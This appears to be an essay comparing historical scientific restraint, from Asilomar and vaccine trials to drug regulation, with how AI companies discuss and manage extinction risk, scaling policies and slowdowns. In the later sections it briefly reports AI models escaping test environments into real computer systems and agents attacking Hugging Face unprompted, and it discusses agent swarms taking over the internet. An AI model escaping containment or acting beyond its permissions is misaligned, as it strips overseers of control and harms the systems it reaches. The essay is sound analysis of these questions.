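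In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of genetic engineering. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its likely danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. The American government issued formal rules based on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

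These scientists expected great medical benefits from genetic engineering but still took a speculative danger seriously before anyone had been hurt. They may even have overestimated it. James Watson, who signed the 1974 appeal, later regretted the episode.

Stopping was easier for the genetic engineering researchers than for the transplant doctors or the flu researchers. No dying patient was asking for genetic engineering yet, and the call for a pause came before most of the experiments it covered, whereas the flu researchers paused after they had made the virus. Self-interest may also have helped, since lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be sued for accidents, and many wanted to act before Congress did. The meeting left out deliberate misuse, so it did not cover all the dangers.

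### Smallpox and Covid-19

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the people trying to eradicate it had good reason to think they were saving millions of lives. The World Health Organization began its intensive campaign in 1967, planning to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in affected countries. In Nigeria, a team that was short of vaccine tried vaccinating only the people around each known case. This worked so well that the campaign adopted it widely. The last natural case was in 1977.

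The smallpox vaccine killed about one in a million people who received it for the first time. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, when the vaccine had become a greater danger to Americans than the disease. But not everyone was careful, even after the success against smallpox. Some vaccinators in South Asia used force, and in 1978 smallpox virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a photographer who worked in the same building.

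Covid-19 vaccines arrived less than a year after scientists identified the virus. Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost money, but nobody would have received a useless or dangerous injection. In 1976, by contrast, Sencer's plan treated making the vaccine and using it as a single decision.

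The main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines together enrolled more than 70,000 people. American regulators wanted at least two months of safety data on half of the participants before allowing general use. Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved range from about 2.5 million by late 2024 to more than 14 million in the first year alone.

Independent monitoring boards oversaw these trials. During a trial, board members can see which patients received the treatment, but the company and the doctors can't. The board can stop the trial if the treatment is clearly harmful or clearly works. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board complained that the company had used outdated figures, and within days AstraZeneca lowered its claim to 76%. The correction was small, but the people who prompted it had seen the data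 and did not work for the company. Roy Woodruff, who tried to correct Teller's claims about the X-ray laser, also had the facts, but his director could stop his letters.

The smallpox and Covid-19 campaigns were as ambitious as the swine flu programme, so ambition alone can't explain why the latter went wrong. Both successful campaigns targeted a disease that was already killing people, which made the benefit easy to measure, and organisers could quickly see whether their methods worked. But a trial was not always enough. Salk's vaccine had passed the largest trial in history, and the disaster came from batches made afterwards.

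### The price of checking

These checks took decades to build, often in response to disasters. In the early 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs are both safe and effective. Since then, the inventor of a drug has had to persuade officials who gain little if it succeeds.

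Officials who approve drugs can be too cautious. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and may appear on television, but nobody knows who most of the people who died waiting for a good one were. AIDS activists argued in the 1980s that the FDA's approval process was too slow for a fatal disease. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* recounts that the agency responded by letting some patients get drugs outside trials and by speeding up approvals.

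The lung cancer drug gefitinib shows why both sides have a point. The FDA approved it early because it shrank tumours in about 10% of patients. A large trial then found no overall survival benefit, and the agency withdrew it for new patients. Researchers had meanwhile discovered mutations that identified most of the people it helped, and the FDA approved it again in 2015 for patients with such mutations. Early access had exposed many people to a drug that did nothing for them, and the later restriction kept it from some who could have benefited.

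Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how sure doctors should be that the treatment works. Suppose a treatment will save 2,000 people a year if it works and kill 500 a year if it doesn't. A one-year trial would show whether it works. Without the trial, doctors would use the treatment for ten years before noticing that it didn't. Skipping the trial saves 2,000 lives if the treatment works and loses 5,000 if it doesn't, so it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 71%. The transplant doctors probably thought their chance was well above that. Overconfidence therefore makes the delay seem to lose more lives than it does, and the loss will seem greatest to someone who expects to save a great many people.

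Waiting for a trial's results can also take less time than people fear. In March 2020, the British RECOVERY trial began randomly assigning hospital patients with Covid-19 to different treatments. By mid-June, researchers had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not save lives. The trial was fast because it was simple and because hospitals across the country made it part of ordinary care. American cancer doctors had not done this with trials of transplants.

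Medicine can learn this way because doctors treat many patients and can carry on after a mistake. After the Cutter vaccine paralysed children, manufacturers made a safer one. A laboratory that might release a pandemic virus can test its filters and train its staff, but it can't run a trial to find out how often a pandemic would result.

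## What AI builders say and how they have acted

The people building superintelligence can't test it on a few hundred volunteers first, so they have to judge its dangers largely by argument. Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, they do much of this in public. The heads of AI companies publish essays about the future they expect, and several have estimated the probability that AI will end in disaster.

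### What they hope to achieve

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He still expects it to cure most major diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained why this feels urgent to him. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

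OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015 as a non-profit that would work for the benefit of humanity, with no need to earn a return for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AI that outperforms people at most paid work, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace.

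In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in an email to Elon Musk. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public when Musk sued OpenAI. Compton and Oppenheimer had reasoned in much the same way about Germany, a far more frightening rival than Google.

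Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer because it attracts staff and customers who care about safety, and rivals copy it to avoid losing them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He thinks the approach works best if the careful company is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

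### How dangerous they say it is

In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in Pillay, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). In February 2025, Musk put the chance that AI will annihilate humanity at 20%. Later that year, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

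Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

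In Jones's models, a 10% risk of extinction was not worth taking for faster economic growth alone, but was acceptable if AI would also double life expectancy. Someone who accepts a 10% risk is therefore relying heavily on AI to find cures. But Jones was comparing AI with no AI, so a person could think the risk worth taking and still prefer to wait a few years if that would reduce it.

The typical AI researcher gives a lower figure than Hubinger's. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of those surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome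 as bad as extinction, though most were still optimistic. The question with the 5% median set no deadline and counted disempowerment as well as death, so anyone who shared Hubinger's view would have given a figure at least as high as his.

Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

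If a sense of mission made builders play down the danger, we would expect them to give lower estimates than equally informed outsiders, as Fouchier did for his bird flu research. Builders' public estimates are higher than the typical researcher's, but they come from people who chose to speak, and Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI. Outsiders also disagree widely with each other. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own.

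It is also unclear whether senior people are more or less worried than their staff. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, heard the opposite from several employees of frontier companies, who thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be true if executives are worried but don't show it, or if the most senior researchers are more worried than the executives above them. A confidential survey that recorded rank would help, but no company seems to have published one.

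Some critics think the builders overestimate how much control they will have. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Even if he is right, the risk still has a probability, because nobody can be sure developers will choose well. Max Tegmark, who runs an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told Pillay he feared that some leaders were "falling prey to wishful thinking" about controlling superintelligence. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, found it odd to expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not to escape its constraints.

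Jacob Coxon, who has worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel locked in a race. If he is right, people at Anthropic are knowingly accepting a risk that people at OpenAI underestimate.

### Promises that gave way

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safety measures for more dangerous models. Under the policy, the company would pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic therefore set a limit before it knew which model would reach it, a precaution that Koessler and colleagues also discuss.

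Anthropic later loosened the policy. It dropped a promise to define each new level of danger before training models at the level below. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model that needed the third level of protection, it changed that level's security rules to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. In February 2026 it abandoned a commitment to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists this change among the gaps between the company's warnings and its conduct. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In place of the commitment, the company promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

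Kaplan may be right, and it can make sense to change a rule that no longer reduces the danger. But each of these changes made it easier for Anthropic to carry on. A limit that is loosened when competition increases protects people least when a company is most tempted to take risks. The changes don't show that Anthropic thought its models had become safer. It seems more likely that the company changed how much risk it would accept than that it changed its estimate of the risk.

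OpenAI has dropped commitments too. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Pillay that several times AI teams had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

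In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. But Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

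Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying the companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what an insider expected than of what the company had done. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

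In November, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared executives would put profit first. People who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell how common the fear is. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

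### Asking for a brake

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

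The signers wanted a slowdown to be possible in case the technology advanced faster than they could handle, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. This is easy to support while continuing to build. Similarly, in the experiment on AI tools for children, parents who learned of a possible harm wanted limits on everyone but didn't reduce their own demand for the tools.

Amodei went further in September, when he called for the industry to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply. The other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that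 within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

He named new evidence and changed his advice because of it, which is how a person who takes a danger seriously should behave. Altman agreed within hours, and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI backed the general direction. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described the four biggest companies setting aside years of feuds in nine hours. At the end of the month, they signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

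A few days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, Nolan reported. He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and also favoured binding rules that might make them all do so. But he argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep building.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing, and would let the government block training as well as releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said companies should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026),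 in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote the pair warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is too far beyond our understanding.

Anthropic made some changes without waiting for a law. It began working with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

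### What the brake would do

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay would slow progress by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the delay because the company's other research does. He estimated that waiting 14 days after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

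These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of events that have never happened. But they suggest that the delay that looks worse for Anthropic helps everyone else less. Lifland supports the outside testing and the government's power to block training. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that companies should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate a deal with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes his company can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

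The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI builders to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days, he changed that to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Other critics doubt the checks themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that evaluators working inside Anthropic will depend on the company, because if they earn much less than the engineers beside them, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He notes that bank supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. The monitoring boards in medical trials are also more independent than these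 evaluators would be. Amodei's proposed law, which came out after Karpf wrote, would partly answer him by making the evaluators compulsory.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had the opposite worry and called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that only large companies could afford to follow the rules. By early December, Congress had passed no new law.

### Marketing and money

One possible reason AI executives warn about extinction is marketing. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, which could impress customers and investors. If marketing were the main reason, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private, and to stop giving warnings when doing so began to hurt them.

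Coxon wrote that the fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone down their language for the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The warnings have also caused the companies trouble. Curi reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026), that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability, and some critics have called for a boycott. Altman and Amodei were also worrying about AI's dangers by 2015 and 2016, long before either was selling a chatbot.

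The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men making machines too clever for anyone else to understand, and that these men now seem to believe it. If so, evidence that they are sincere doesn't count against his argument, and it is hard to say what evidence would.

The behavior of three people, a small sample, doesn't fit the idea that money explains the companies' conduct. That idea implies that people who own shares should play down the danger, and that those who resign over safety should usually wait until they have received their shares. Earlier critics, particularly at Google, left after years of work and had presumably received their stock. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still has shares in OpenAI.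 Hubinger and Marks spoke out while their employer was preparing to go public.

The companies fit it better than these employees do. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which went ahead in November. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes simple greed a less likely motive, though Bankman-Fried made a similar promise. Quartz noted that Amodei himself has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

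Caution may not have cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's rise is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every announcement of restraint involves a sacrifice.

### Rivals and recruits

Competition explains more of what AI companies have done than money alone. A company that fears its rivals would be expected to weaken promises that bind only itself and support rules that bind everyone. Anthropic weakened its own promises in February 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported shared rules in the autumn. Marks also named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons companies keep building. The Next Web called the situation a trap, because everyone seems to believe in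 the danger but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

A race can lead people to act recklessly even if no one misjudges the risk. But the race does not explain why they joined it, and racers can misjudge each other. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Someone who exaggerates a rival's carelessness will overestimate the good she does by finishing first.

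The companies' staff may also differ from other people before they join. Those who think the work is too dangerous don't apply, and some who change their minds resign, so the people who remain should tolerate more risk than average. Coxon and Hubinger may be an example. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Their estimates of it seem to have been similar, so they probably disagreed about what they should do. Hubinger believes Anthropic is "trying its best", while Coxon thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

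Selection could equally explain why Anthropic's staff give such high estimates. A company founded by people who worry about AI will hire others who do, so their worry is little evidence of how working there affects anyone's judgment. If critics like Coxon keep leaving, the company will also lose the people most likely to object when it loosens another promise.

### Belief in salvation

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent that works for days without supervision and has access to hacking tools. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their revenue. Since he thinks money can't explain why they continue, he suspects they are driven by a "technological salvation ideology" in which superintelligence will either heal the world or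 destroy it.

Newport calls this a guess, and his claim about revenue is doubtful. According to Karpf, Anthropic was boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. It could reach a market that large only by doing a large share of the world's paid work, which would be difficult with agents that need constant supervision. Newport may be right, though, that few customers need hacking tools.

Companies evidently don't need a story about saving humanity from extinction to join the AI race. The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Meta talked much less about extinction than Amodei or Musk did, but their companies spent enormous sums on AI as well. Google's Sundar Pichai said in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving fast, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to spread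 the technology widely so that nobody could control it alone. The comparison is imperfect, since Nadella also hoped AI would do for the whole world what the industrial revolution did for the West, and Google owns DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

Anthropic talks about AI's potential for both cures and catastrophe more than most of its rivals do, yet it has not been the least cautious company. It was the first to promise to let in outside evaluators. This could be because believing the stakes are vast makes people more careful, or because safety is the company's way of standing out, which Amodei openly says it is.

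### Getting there first

The builders may have calculated that going ahead, but more slowly, will save the most lives. Amodei would like an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In Bostrom's 2026 calculation, which counts only people alive now, a two-year delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points. Someone who is impatient to save lives, puts the risk at 10% or more, and thinks that safety research works should therefore ask for the delay.

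A company that reasons this way should also be able to say what probability of disaster would make it stop, but frontier companies rarely state one.

The harder part of the calculation is whether joining the race helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would have a 15% chance of killing everyone if a company stayed out and left it to its rivals. If the company joins and wins, its greater care cuts the risk to 8%. If it joins and loses, the extra competition has made the winner hurry, and the risk is 17%. With a probability p of winning, the overall risk is

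8p + 17(1 − p)

per cent, which is below 15% only if the company has more than a 22% chance of winning. Now suppose that it has overrated its own care, and that the risk if it wins would really be 14%. It would then need more than a 67% chance.

A founder could therefore judge the danger of AI correctly and still make it worse by overestimating how much safer she is than everyone else. Several founders have bet on being safer than their rivals, though at most one of their companies can be the most careful. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they wanted to build it more carefully. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and launched xAI the same year, arguing that his approach would be safer.
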